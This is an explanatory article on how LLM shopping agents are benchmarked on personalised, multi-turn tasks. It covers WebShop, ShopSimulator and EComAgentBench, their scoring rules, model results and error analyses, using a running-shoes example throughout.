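# How LLM shopping agents are tested on personalised, multi-turn tasks

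## What a shopping agent does and how it is tested

A shopping agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) that searches a product catalogue with tools, talks to a shopper, and recommends or buys a product. Ordinary shop search returns a list for the shopper to choose from. A shopping agent does some or all of the choosing, so it can fail in ways that a search box cannot, such as ignoring a shoe size it has on file or buying before finding out what the shopper needs. Researchers measure such failures with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results.

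By late 2026 the large technology companies were offering these agents to the public. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping works inside Amazon's own store, and more than 400 million customers had used it in the previous twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Meta's agent, Muse, shops across many sites, though Amazon blocked it in September. In November Google made the task mode of its Gemini assistant free in six countries and added card payments for US users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can pay through a new ChatGPT Wallet, but the user still reviews the items and the total and approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). People seem happier to take advice from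 these products than to let them make purchases. While 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, only 23% trust it to handle transactions (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*).

### One shopping trip

An episode is one complete test run, from the shopper's first message to the agent's final decision. Suppose a shopper asks for waterproof trail running shoes under €120. The agent turns the request into a search query. If it has access to a stored profile (a record of the shopper's details, preferences or history), it can also look there, and in this example it would find size 42 and wide feet. It opens product pages to check materials, widths, prices and sellers. At any point it can ask the shopper a clarifying question. This shopper also wants the shoes to be black and to come from a seller authorised by the brand, but will say so only if asked.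 Finally, the agent compares the candidates and chooses one.

Now suppose that the agent reads the profile, asks nothing, and buys a pair of trail running shoes with these properties:

| Requirement | Where the agent can find it | The pair it bought |
|---|---|---|
| Waterproof | First message | Waterproof |
| Under €120 | First message | €110 |
| Size 42 | Stored profile | Size 42 |
| Wide fit | Stored profile | Wide |
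| Black | Only by asking | Blue |
| Authorised seller | Only by asking | Unauthorised seller |

A requirement is one condition the purchase must meet. Four of these six are hidden requirements, which are missing from the first message, so the agent has to find them in the profile or by asking. Whether the blue shoes count as a near miss or a failure depends on the scoring rule. On an approval screen like the one in ChatGPT Wallet, the shopper would probably notice the wrong colour, but the seller's standing is easier to overlook.

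### The parts of a test

To run hundreds of shopping tasks like this and grade them automatically, researchers have to simulate a shop and a customer and decide in advance what counts as a good purchase.

The shop is a catalogue, usually a frozen copy of real product listings. Freezing it keeps the right answer from changing when a seller raises a price or runs out of stock. Test catalogues are much smaller than real ones. Google's Universal Cart, a shopping cart inside Google Search and the Gemini app, uses 60 billion listings, according to *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026). *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes about 1.3 million products collected from the Chinese marketplace Taobao, but its tests use a much smaller curated part of them. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses 3.7 million Amazon products and 21.4 million customer reviews.

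The agent accesses the catalogue through tools, which are functions it can call by name. Du and colleagues provide ten. Some search and filter the catalogue or fetch product details and reviews, one does simple arithmetic, and one submits the final recommendation. They chose tools over a simulated website to test shopping separately from web navigation.

Real shops already hold plenty of customer data that could go into a stored profile. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, argues that Alexa for Shopping has an advantage over outside agents because it already has the customer's purchase history, address and payment details, Constantin reports. Muse has to ask for such data, and one of its first questions is whether the user would like to connect an email account and calendar, according to NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). Most researchers can't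 get real records because of privacy, so Wang and colleagues had a language model draft the profiles and human annotators revise them. Wang and colleagues give the agent the profile from the start, whereas Du and colleagues require it to call a tool to see the shopper's preferences.

During the test, a script or a language model plays the customer. Du and colleagues use a script that gives a fixed answer when the agent's question contains a suitable keyword. Wang and colleagues instruct a language model to open with a vague wish and give details only when asked. The payment company Visa also had an AI agent play the customer when it tested 22 shopping agents in 2026. In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, Roberts (2026) describes how a customer might need a television that works with a child's games console, supports the Dolby Vision picture format and comes with a 30-day return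 window, but volunteer only some of these requirements.

For many of these tasks, the researchers first choose a target product, the catalogue item that counts as the right answer, and then derive the shopper's request from it. This guarantees that the catalogue holds at least one good answer, but other products may also fit the request. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues had annotators confirm that no similar product fully satisfied the instruction, while Du and colleagues accept the target and any other product that meets every requirement.

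Researchers grade agents using checks, each a pass-or-fail test of one requirement, such as whether the price is under €120. (Du and colleagues call them rubrics.) A few lines of code can check a price. Deciding whether customer reviews support the claim that a phone charger works both standing up and lying down requires reading, so researchers use a judge model, a language model that grades an episode or a single check. The final grade either requires every check to pass or gives partial credit. An agent can succeed once by luck, which is one reason to repeat the test. Visa sent each agent on 15 shopping trips.

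An agent may search nine times and open twenty product pages after a single message from the shopper, without ever writing back. Wang and colleagues therefore use "multi-turn" only for exchanges between agent and user, and call a series of actions in the shop "multi-step". Du and colleagues limit the two separately, to 100 tool calls and ten rounds of clarifying questions, although their agent also asks its questions through a tool.

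### WebShop

Much of this test setup dates from 2022, when Yao, Chen and colleagues at Princeton University published *WebShop*. They built a simulated shopping site from 1,181,436 Amazon products in fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. To make each task, they showed a crowd worker a product's title, category, attributes and buying options, and paid 15 cents for an instruction that would lead an assistant to that product. The workers wrote 12,087 instructions, averaging about 16 words. One example is a request for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars.

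The agent starts on a search page. It types a query and receives up to 50 results, ten to a page. It can open an item, read the description, go back, search again, and select options such as size or colour. Pressing the Buy button ends the episode, and a formula compares the purchase with the instruction:

$$
r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price met}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}
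$$

"Price met" is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit and 0 otherwise. The type factor lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how closely the product's title and category resemble the target's. Without it, an agent could earn full marks for buying the wrong kind of product. Butter and plant-based meat, for example, may both be cruelty-free, non-GMO and available in packs of two.

The sneaker instruction contains two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. A waterproof, soft-soled sneaker that costs 80 dollars but comes in the wrong colour would earn 3/4. Yao and colleagues report the average of these values as a score out of 100, and also a success rate, which is the share of episodes that earn the full 1. A product other than the target can also earn a 1. ShopSimulator later kept the formula as its "loose" score and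 added a stricter one.

The score and the success rate can differ widely. Yao and colleagues tried a simple rule that pastes the whole instruction into the search box and buys the first result without selecting any options. It scored 45.6 out of 100 but succeeded in 9.6% of tasks. Such a simple rule can earn nearly half the maximum score, which is a good reason to look at the success rate first. The best agent succeeded in 29% of tasks and the human experts in 59.6%. The researchers suspected that some of the crowd workers lacked the patience the task requires, so the human figure may be low.

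These results are weak evidence about the models of 2026. The WebShop agents combined BERT and BART, small language models by present standards, and learned from about a thousand recorded human shopping trips. Two of the side experiments are still relevant. In one, the researchers trained the agent further with the partial-credit formula as its reward. The average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4, while the success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. That drop is too small to mean anything alone, but the agent had also learned to settle for a product sooner. It visited about half as many pages per episode as before, and its score for choosing the right options fell from 45.2 to 38.9.

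The other experiment separated searching from choosing. The researchers wrote a program that had access to the grading formula and tried every product and every combination of options in the search results. Even when it used the unedited instruction as the search query, the program succeeded in 85.4% of tasks. The search results therefore usually contained a suitable product, and the agents mostly failed at picking it out and selecting the right options.

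### What WebShop left out

In WebShop, the instruction contains everything the shopper needs, so the agent cannot lose points over a detail that the worker did not write down. The agent has no profile to read and nobody to ask. The paper's "hidden attributes" are labels that the researchers attach to products for grading and keep out of the agent's sight. The instruction already expresses, in the worker's own words, every attribute that the formula counts, so these labels are not hidden requirements.

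This simplicity makes a disputed result easy to trace. The search engine always returns the same results for the same query, a formula computes the grade, and no language model plays the customer or the judge.

A WebShop score cannot distinguish an agent that would have asked about the colour from one that would have guessed. Du and colleagues object that when the opening message contains every requirement, a long episode gives the agent nothing new to discover. Their results suggest that such tests make agents look better than they are. All seven models they tested satisfied a larger share of the requirements in the shopper's message than of those in the profile or those they had to ask about. Wahba reports similar problems in Visa's test, where many agents misunderstood the shopper's preferences or did not know what to ask, such as whether a television had to work with a games console.

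Buying the running shoes would be a much easier task in WebShop's format. The shopper would ask at the outset for waterproof black trail running shoes, wide, in size 42, for under €120. The request would leave out the condition about the seller, because the formula has no term for it. An agent that never asks questions could do well, since the request would already include the colour.

Later researchers gradually added dialogue and personal profiles to the tests. Wang and colleagues list ChatShop, from 2024, as having dialogue with the shopper but no personal profile. Their own ShopSimulator has both. A language model plays the customer, so the results also depend on how well it plays that role.

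## ShopSimulator: partial and full credit for a purchase

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which owns Taobao, built ShopSimulator from a June 2025 snapshot of that marketplace. They released it in January 2026 and presented it in July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The agent shops much as in WebShop, but some settings also give it a stored profile to read, a simulated shopper to talk to, or both.

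### Building the tasks

The researchers started from the 50 million products that Taobao displayed most often and cut them to roughly 20,000 for the tests, because searching the full catalogue takes too much time and computing power. They dropped broad categories with fewer than ten sub-categories, had the language model GPT-4o rate the others for complexity and variety, and kept about 120 popular, similar products in each remaining sub-category. Shopping from the smaller catalogue is still hard, because an agent that has found the badminton shoes has to tell about 120 pairs apart, and many of them are cushioned, unisex and within budget.

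For each task, an annotator looked at one product's title, category, shop, options, attributes and price, then wrote a request for it in everyday language without copying the title or its keywords. One published request is for genuine unisex badminton shoes in blue and white, size 40, with cushioning, wear resistance and a wide fit, for at most 550 yuan. The target product is a Yonex pair listed at 528 yuan.

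The badminton example suggests that the annotators had difficulty ruling out every other suitable product. The target's colour option is white and navy, but the same listing offers another Yonex model in white and blue, which fits the request just as well. In the paper's sample run, the agent buys the white-and-blue pair. Whether that purchase earns full marks depends on how loosely the grading program compares the two names.

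The researchers also prepared a shopper profile for 4,726 tasks. They moved lasting facts about the shopper, such as favourite brands, from the request into the profile, and left the details of the particular purchase in the request. The badminton player's profile gives her shoe size, a strong preference for Yonex and Asics, a usual price range of 200 to 800 yuan, and her recent searches for cushioned, wear-resistant shoes. It also records how often she uses coupons, how she pays and how much she cares about pet supplies, so the agent has to work out which entries matter. In 67% of these tasks, the profile contains less than 40% of the clues to the shopper's preferences.

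Qwen3-235B, one of Alibaba's own models, plays the shopper. It waits to be asked for details and must refuse any purchase until the agent has heard them all. It must also give a simple reason for refusing, which gives the agent a second way to learn what the shopper wants. In the published multi-turn example, the agent asks about budget, brand and size, then proposes a black-and-white pair. The shopper objects to the colour and mentions the wide fit. The agent's third proposal meets every requirement it has heard, and only then does the shopper give the exact model number it wants. A real customer who knew the model number would probably have mentioned it earlier. EComAgentBench uses scripted answers, which prevent the shopper from improvising like this.

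The profile and the dialogue combine into four settings:

- **Single-turn, no profile.** The first message contains every requirement, as in WebShop.
- **Single-turn with a profile.** The agent receives a shortened request and the profile, and cannot ask anything.
- **Multi-turn, no profile.** The agent has to draw the hidden requirements out of the shopper.
- **Multi-turn with a profile.** Some hidden requirements are in the profile and the agent can ask about the rest.

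ShopSimulator has 1,459 test tasks without a profile and 1,343 with one, and each is used for both single-turn and multi-turn episodes. The agent may take up to 30 actions in a single-turn episode and 40 in a multi-turn one, where each message to the shopper counts as an action.

### Three ways to grade a purchase

The loose score is WebShop's formula, with the category match in place of the type factor. It pools attributes, options and price into a single fraction. For the strict score, the researchers work out a separate fraction for each dimension and multiply them:

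$$
r_{\text{strict}} = r_{\text{category}} \times \frac{\text{attributes met}}{\text{attributes requested}} \times \frac{\text{options met}}{\text{options requested}} \times \text{price met}
$$

Success is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.

The running shoes from the earlier example are waterproof, wide, size 42 and €110, but they are blue and from an unauthorised seller. ShopSimulator's product attributes include labels such as "authentic", so the seller condition can count as an attribute. The pair then meets two of three attributes (waterproof and wide fit, but not authorised seller) and one of two options (size, but not colour). The price is within the limit and the category is right. The loose score is (2 + 1 + 1) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 4/6, or 0.67. The strict score is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1, or 0.33, and success is 0.

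Other mistakes lead to different gaps between the scores:

| What is wrong with the pair | Loose | Strict | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Colour and seller | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Colour and size | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Price (€125) | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair of shoes that fails one dimension completely gets a strict score of 0, however good it is otherwise. None of the three scores accounts for how much a requirement matters to the shopper. A runner might accept blue shoes but could not wear a pair two sizes too small, yet both mistakes lower the scores by the same amount.

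A program does all the matching without a judge model, so anyone can reproduce a grade exactly. The category factor is 1 if the two products came from the same search query, share at least two levels of the category tree, or have sufficiently similar titles. Otherwise it is 0.5 or lower. The program accepts approximate text matches for attributes and options, and if an attribute is missing from the product's list, it searches the title and description. It does not verify sellers' claims, so a shoe counts as waterproof whenever the seller has written that it is.

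### Results by setting

The table gives the share of episodes that ended in success, in per cent, for eight of the fourteen models.

| Model | Single-turn | Single-turn, profile | Multi-turn | Multi-turn, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.8 | 36.4 | 29.3 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 33.7 | 26.7 | 31.2 | 22.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.3 | 32.2 | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.9 | 35.7 | 31.6 | 28.1 |
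| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.3 | 29.2 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.1 | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28.0 | 26.8 | 24.3 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1 | 17.2 | 6.5 | 13.6 |

GPT-5 had the highest average success rate over the four settings, 32.7%. From the easiest setting to the hardest, which has both a profile and a dialogue, its success rate fell by almost 17 points, while its loose score fell by only nine, from 63.9 to 54.9. In the hardest setting, it earned more than half the available partial credit but got about three in four purchases wrong. Across the board, models usually got the category and price right and made their mistakes in the finer attributes and options.

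The table above omits Gemini 2.5 Pro because its row in the published results contains an error. The row lists a multi-turn success rate of 29.1% and an average strict score of 23.75. Every successful episode earns a strict score of 1, so the success rate cannot exceed the average strict score.

Of the other thirteen models, eleven succeeded less often when they had to draw out the requirements in conversation. Success rates fell most for the small models, with Qwen3-32B dropping from 19.7% to 3.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained eight points and DeepSeek-R1 four, though Wang and colleagues call the decline consistent and do not explain these exceptions. The shopper's refusals may be part of the reason, since in a single-turn episode nobody tells the agent that it has picked the wrong product. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 26.7 actions per multi-turn episode, compared with 10.2 per single-turn episode,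 so it had time to act on such corrections.

In *Let It Flow* (2025), Weixun Wang, Xu and colleagues at Alibaba describe their own agent model, ROME, and report a second set of results on the benchmark, which they call ShopAgent. They tested thirteen models three times each, and twelve scored lower in multi-turn than in single-turn. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 36.2% to 30.7% and GLM-4.6 from 33.8% to 22.1%, while GPT-5 mini improved slightly. The two teams are largely the same people, so these results are not an independent check. DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 38.9% in the single-turn test here but 31.9% in the ShopSimulator paper, so it is safer to compare models within one paper than across the two. All these models date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may well do better.

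The multi-turn results depend on how well Qwen3-235B simulates a shopper. To check this, Wang and colleagues had expert annotators take over as the shopper in 20 tasks. Three of the four models tested had the same success rate with either kind of shopper, and the fourth, DeepSeek-R1, did slightly better with the humans (36.7% against 33.3%). This is somewhat reassuring, but 20 tasks are too few to detect a moderate difference.

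### When a profile helps

A profile gives the agent facts it would otherwise have to ask for, but only some models did better with one. In single-turn episodes, success with a profile was about four points higher for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but four points lower for GPT-5 and seven points lower for o3. The changes for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B were under two points, which chance alone could produce with about 1,400 tasks in each condition.

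The tasks with a profile are also a separate set with rewritten requests, so they may be somewhat harder or easier than the tasks without one for reasons unrelated to the profile. But this would not explain why some models scored higher with a profile and others scored lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that a profile narrows the search early on but also brings in irrelevant facts, which some agents treat as extra requirements.

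In multi-turn episodes, agents took far fewer actions when they had a profile. GPT-4.1 needed 11.4 actions instead of 24.3 and succeeded about as often. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 26.7 actions to 13.6, but its success rate dropped from 38.3% to 25.4%. Claude seems to have relied on the profile for things it should have discussed with the shopper, although the paper doesn't test this directly.

### How Claude Sonnet 4 failed

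Wang and colleagues drew up a list of error types by hand from a small number of tasks, then had GPT-5 classify the errors in all the episodes that Claude Sonnet 4 failed. They don't report comparing GPT-5's labels with human ones, so the percentages are rough.

The purchase was the weakest step. In failed multi-turn episodes, GPT-5 judged that 46% of purchases went ahead without the agent confirming important details, and that another 31% came after the shopper had refused the product or changed the request. The 31% may make Claude look more reckless than it was, because some of the purchases after a refusal probably followed its instructions. The agent is told not to buy after a refusal, but it is also told to buy the most suitable product before it runs out of turns, and to buy at once, without confirming, if the shopper says goodbye. An agent that buys nothing scores 0.

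Errors were less common in the other actions. About 15% of searches left out an important attribute already available to the agent, and 12% of clicks went against a firm requirement. For questions, the most common error was failing to ask for missing information (9%).

GPT-5 classified the profile errors in failed single-turn episodes. Underuse, where the agent ignores relevant facts in the profile, made up 56% of these errors. Over-reading, where it draws overly specific conclusions from those facts, made up 36%. In the remaining 9%, the agent confused what the shopper needed now with what they generally like. Because these shares total about 100%, they give the mix of profile errors, not the number of failures the profile caused.

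An agent that buys the running shoes in size 41 when the profile lists size 42 has underused the profile. Relying too heavily on the profile is harder to spot, because the same behaviour can be right or wrong depending on the shopper. In the sample run with the badminton player's profile, the agent includes "YONEX" in its first search although the shopper has not mentioned a brand. The guess saves time because the target is a Yonex shoe, but if she had wanted to try another brand, the same search could have hidden the right pair.

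Work outside shopping also suggests that over-reading is a general weakness. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether chat agents that remember their users make too much of what they remember. Agents with a memory scored 26% to 61% lower than the same agents without one. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) covers three versions of the problem: returning to the same preference until it becomes tiresome, bringing up private facts in the wrong setting, and personalising answers unnecessarily. Shopping agents make a slightly different error, turning a mild preference into a firm requirement, but in each case the agent gives a stored fact more weight than the situation calls for.

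### Training on the loose and the strict score

ShopSimulator also includes about 25,000 training tasks, and Wang and colleagues used them to train Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the fourteen models, separately for each setting. One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate recorded examples, in this case 6,000 successful episodes by GPT-4.1. The other was reinforcement learning. Here the model attempts each task eight times, and the training makes the kind of behaviour that scored well more likely. The researchers ran it once with the loose score as the reward and once with the strict score. The success rates, in per cent, were:

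| Training | Single-turn | Single-turn, profile | Multi-turn | Multi-turn, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 17.2 | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Imitation | 32.5 | 31.0 | 29.3 | 30.5 |
| Reinforcement, loose score | 28.1 | 33.0 | 18.6 | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement, strict score | 30.2 | 38.4 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with strict score | 38.9 | 57.3 | 35.5 | 34.4 |

The loose score works fairly well as a reward. Training on it doubled the success rate in the plain single-turn setting, whereas similar training did not raise the WebShop agents' success rate. Training on the strict score did better by two to five points in three settings and equally well in the fourth, although the paper describes the advantage as consistent. In all four settings, agents trained on the strict score also had higher loose scores than those trained on the loose score.

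The running shoes example helps explain the difference. Correcting either the colour or the seller would raise the loose score from 0.67 to 0.83. Correcting the seller would raise the strict score from 0.33 to 0.50, but correcting the colour would raise it to 0.67, because this purchase scores worst on options. Under the strict score, the agent therefore gains most by improving its weakest dimension, which in ShopSimulator is usually options. In the single-turn setting with a profile, 42% of options matched after training on the loose score and 47% after training on the strict one.

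Each method has only one published result per setting, so some of these gaps might shrink if the researchers repeated the training. The bottom row of the table has the best result in every setting, but we can't tell how much of that is due to the strict score, because the researchers never combined imitation with the loose score.

Imitation alone made the agent worse at using profiles, while reinforcement learning made it better. The agent ignored profile facts in 28% of single-turn episodes before any training and in 42% after imitation alone. Reinforcement learning with the strict score brought this down to 18%, and combining the two methods brought it down to 8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model can pick up the routine of shopping from examples, but learns to respect preferences by trying and being graded. The combined agent's 57.3% is also well above GPT-5's 36.4% in the same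 setting, though GPT-5 had no training on these tasks. The combined agent bought something in only 83% of episodes. A poor purchase often earns nothing under the strict score, so the agent may have learned not to buy when in doubt.

Even the combined training reached at most about 35% in the multi-turn settings. The researchers attribute this to the agent having to keep reading preferences, asking questions and searching the shop over a long episode. In the setting without a profile, the trained agent bought something in 98% of episodes and kept to the price limit in 85%, but it matched only 43% of the options, and success requires matching all of them. The shopper mentions an option only when the agent asks about it or proposes something that doesn't fit, so the agent's weak point seems to be finding out exactly which version the shopper wants.

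The agent also had few opportunities to ask questions. After the combined training it took about eight actions per episode, compared with 29 after imitation alone. A search, a click on a product, two option choices and the purchase use five of those eight. More questions might have helped, but nobody has tested this, and successful episodes were shorter than failed ones. Some of the remaining failures may come from the tasks. A human shop assistant would also struggle with a shopper who turns down a suitable pair of badminton shoes because it has the wrong model number.

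## EComAgentBench: requirements hidden in a profile and behind questions

ShopSimulator's scores show how far a purchase fell short, but not whether the agent overlooked something in the profile or failed to ask. Du and colleagues at the online marketplace Shopee published EComAgentBench in June 2026 to tell these failures apart. Each check has a source tag that records where the agent could have learned of the requirement: in the shopper's request, in the stored profile or by asking.

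The benchmark has 662 tasks based on real Amazon products, mostly electronics and related goods. The agent can make up to 100 tool calls and ask up to ten questions, and it must end by recommending exactly one product. It is told that the requirements come from three sources and that it must consult them all, so an agent that never asks a question is not following its instructions. Accuracy is the share of tasks in which the agent recommends the target or another product that meets every requirement.

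### Writing the answer key first

To make a task, the researchers take a product from the catalogue and extract some of its features as requirements. Code turns each requirement into a check with a type, a catalogue field, an expected value and a source. A language model writes the request, the profile and the shopper's answers only after these checks are set, so it cannot change what counts as correct. If the model also wrote the requirements, its mistakes would end up in the answer key.

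A task has ten checks on average, six from the request and two each from the profile and the shopper's answers. Before accepting a task, the researchers run automated tests. One rejects any request that contains a hidden value word for word, and another confirms that every requirement behind a question has keywords and an answer. A final test confirms that the target meets all the requirements and that each source supports the ones assigned to it.

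Of 921 candidate tasks, 259 failed and were dropped. A requirement was missing from the request in 80 of them, the checks did not fit the catalogue in 79, and 49 revealed information that should have stayed hidden. Most of the others asked for the absence of a feature in a way that made no sense. Du and colleagues reweighted the results to match the original mix of tasks, in case dropping these had favoured certain kinds of request, and no model's accuracy changed by more than half a point.

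### The wireless-charger task

In one published task, a shopper wants a wireless charger whose reviews mention that it charges a phone standing up or lying down and that its angle is adjustable. The charger must work with a "Google LG Nexus4" and an operating system called "2-COIN". It must also have five listed features, sit on a desk, and use "the older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", which means micro USB. "2-COIN" is an error in the Amazon listing, and the researchers kept such errors so that the requirements would still match the catalogue.

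The profile belongs to a logistics coordinator in Chicago who goes bouldering, plays the guitar and has a cat. Only two entries matter for the purchase: the charger must work with smartphones and be black. Both are listed under "product requirements", so the agent can find them there, whereas a ShopSimulator profile mixes useful preferences with irrelevant ones.

The last two requirements are behind questions. The shopper gives each answer only if the agent's question contains one of these keywords:

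| Hidden requirement | Keywords that release the answer |
|---|---|
| Average rating of at least 3.5 stars | rating, reviews, stars, average rating, score, feedback, rated |
| USB connection | connectivity, connectivity technology, connection, plug, interface, port, cable |

To any other question, the shopper replies that he isn't sure and suggests asking about something more specific, such as features or specifications.

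In the published run, GPT-5.4 opens the profile and then asks five questions. It first asks whether the trapezoidal connector is micro USB, whether the charger should use micro USB or USB-C, whether black is essential, and whether the shopper wants a stand or a flat pad. None of these four questions gets an answer, although a real customer could probably have answered them all. GPT-5.4 then asks whether the reviews must say that the charger works standing up or lying down. This question contains the word "reviews", so the shopper replies that he wants at least 3.5 stars.

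GPT-5.4 finds the right charger within its next four calls. It checks the rating, looks at some alternatives and searches customer reviews 13 times. Its longer search phrases return nothing, so it tries shorter ones such as "positions" and "vertically" until it finds support for both opinions. On its 32nd call it recommends the charger and passes all 12 checks.

One of those checks is for the USB connection, which the agent never managed to ask about. The shopper's request for micro USB already implied a USB connection, but the test for leaked answers would miss this because it searches for the hidden value's exact wording.

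### Types and tags

Each check also has one of six types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Attribute | The colour is black |
| Number | The average rating is at least 3.5 |
| Product identity | The title contains "Wireless Charger" |
| Exclusion | The product is not waterproof |
| Budget | The total after a voucher is within the shopper's limit |
| Review opinion | Reviews support the claim that the charger works standing up or lying down |

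A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compares the recommended product with the expected value in each check.

Source tags on the earlier example show that the running shoes pass all three checks from the request (trail running shoes, waterproof, under €120) and both from the profile (size 42, wide fit), but fail both that depend on questions (black, authorised seller). The agent searched well and used the profile, but failed because it didn't ask the user about colour or seller.

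ShopSimulator would give this pair a strict score of 0.33. It would give the same score to a narrow, size 41 black pair from an authorised seller, even though the agent that chose it would have failed for a different reason, ignoring the profile. The tags separate these two cases, but they don't show whether an agent never asked or asked and then disregarded the answer. A researcher has to read the transcript to find that out.

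### Accuracy and checks met

Du and colleagues tested seven models. The table gives each model's accuracy (%) and the share of checks it met (%), overall and by source.

| Model | Accuracy | All checks | Request | Profile | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 72.8 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0 | 81.0 | 88.1 | 69.8 | 70.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4 | 73.4 | 79.9 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
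| GPT-5 | 39.6 | 76.1 | 85.7 | 58.6 | 64.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.6 | 73.5 | 83.5 | 57.3 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6 | 72.7 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5 | 59.0 | 68.8 | 43.1 | 45.4 |

Most models did slightly worse on requirements hidden in the profile than on those hidden behind questions. Nearly all the models opened the profile, so the researchers conclude that agents have more trouble using hidden information than retrieving it. That is a fair reading of the profile results, and it is consistent with ShopSimulator, where Claude Sonnet 4 ignored facts in the profile. It can't explain the question results in the same way, because some models asked hardly any questions.

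Claude Opus 4.6 scored ten points higher than GPT-5.4 on accuracy, the share of tasks passed, but met fewer of the individual checks. This can happen partly because accuracy, like ShopSimulator's success rate, counts a nearly correct task as a failure.

The other reason is that Opus often ran out of tool calls. It recommended nothing in 15.4% of tasks and so failed every check in them, while GPT-5.4 left only 0.6% unfinished. (The paper's total of 12,467 failed checks adds up only if it includes the unfinished tasks.) Among the tasks each model finished, Opus passed about 67% and met about 90% of the checks, while GPT-5.4 passed about 47% and met about 81%. So when Opus did recommend a product, it tended to choose better than GPT-5.4, although the tasks Opus left unfinished were probably harder than average.

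Accuracy also depended on what the shopper wanted to buy. Averaged over the seven models, it ranged from 22% for cameras to 54% for office products. Because accuracy varied so much among similar goods, the results may not carry over to clothes or food. The models' reasoning settings also differed, with the GPT models running at medium effort, Kimi and MiniMax on a fixed thinking budget, and Qwen without a reasoning mode.

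### Early and late askers

The models fall roughly into two groups. Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 search at length and ask the user questions late, if at all. The GPT models search less and ask early. The table shows averages per task, with the timing of the first question given on a scale from 0% (start of the episode) to 100% (end).

| Model | Searches | Questions | First question | Tasks finished |
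|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.8 | 0.3 | 50% | 84.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.6 | 0.5 | 51% | 88.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 50% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 6% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 18% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.6 | 3.1 | 27% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.8 | 2.0 | 42% | 100% |

The models that asked late questioned the shopper in only 10% to 20% of tasks, while GPT-5.4 did so in every task. Neither approach was clearly better. GPT-5.4 asked more than ten times as many questions as Opus, but its pass rate on the checks that depend on those questions was only two percentage points higher.

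These models differ in much more than when they ask, so comparing them shows little about the effect of timing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested timing directly by removing information from work tasks and supplying it at fixed points in the run. On one set of short tool-use tasks, agents missing the goal succeeded at least once in three tries on 78% of tasks if they learned it 10% of the way through, and on 50% if they learned it 30% of the way through. Learning it 70% of the way through was no better than never learning it. Supplying a missing input, such as which data source to use, helped until about halfway. A shopping agent that learned late that the customer wanted trail shoes rather than road shoes would presumably have wasted most of its search, while one that learned the colour late might only have to go back to the results.

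Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and succeeded in 3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% and succeeded in 11%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers suspect that the quality of the questions matters more than the number, but other differences between the models could also explain the result.

Newer models still rarely ask questions, at least outside shopping. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. In its information tasks, where users leave the most unsaid, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of cases (23.0% and 11.8%). Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 24% were about one the user had left out. In the charger example, GPT-5.4 similarly asked whether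 black was essential, just after reading in the profile that the shopper wanted black.

### Implicit wording and review evidence

A requirement can be hard to recognise even when it is in the request. In the charger task, the request describes the connector as trapezoidal and the tabletop mount as "made to rest flat on a desk". The agent has to translate both descriptions into the catalogue's terms before it can check either requirement.

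The more requirements the request only implied, the fewer tasks the models passed. Their average accuracy was 51.8% with zero or one implied requirement, 36.1% with two, and 27.2% with three or more. Having more checks did not lower accuracy. It averaged 34.8% on tasks with eight or nine checks and 43.4% on those with eleven or more, perhaps because extra details make the target easier to single out.

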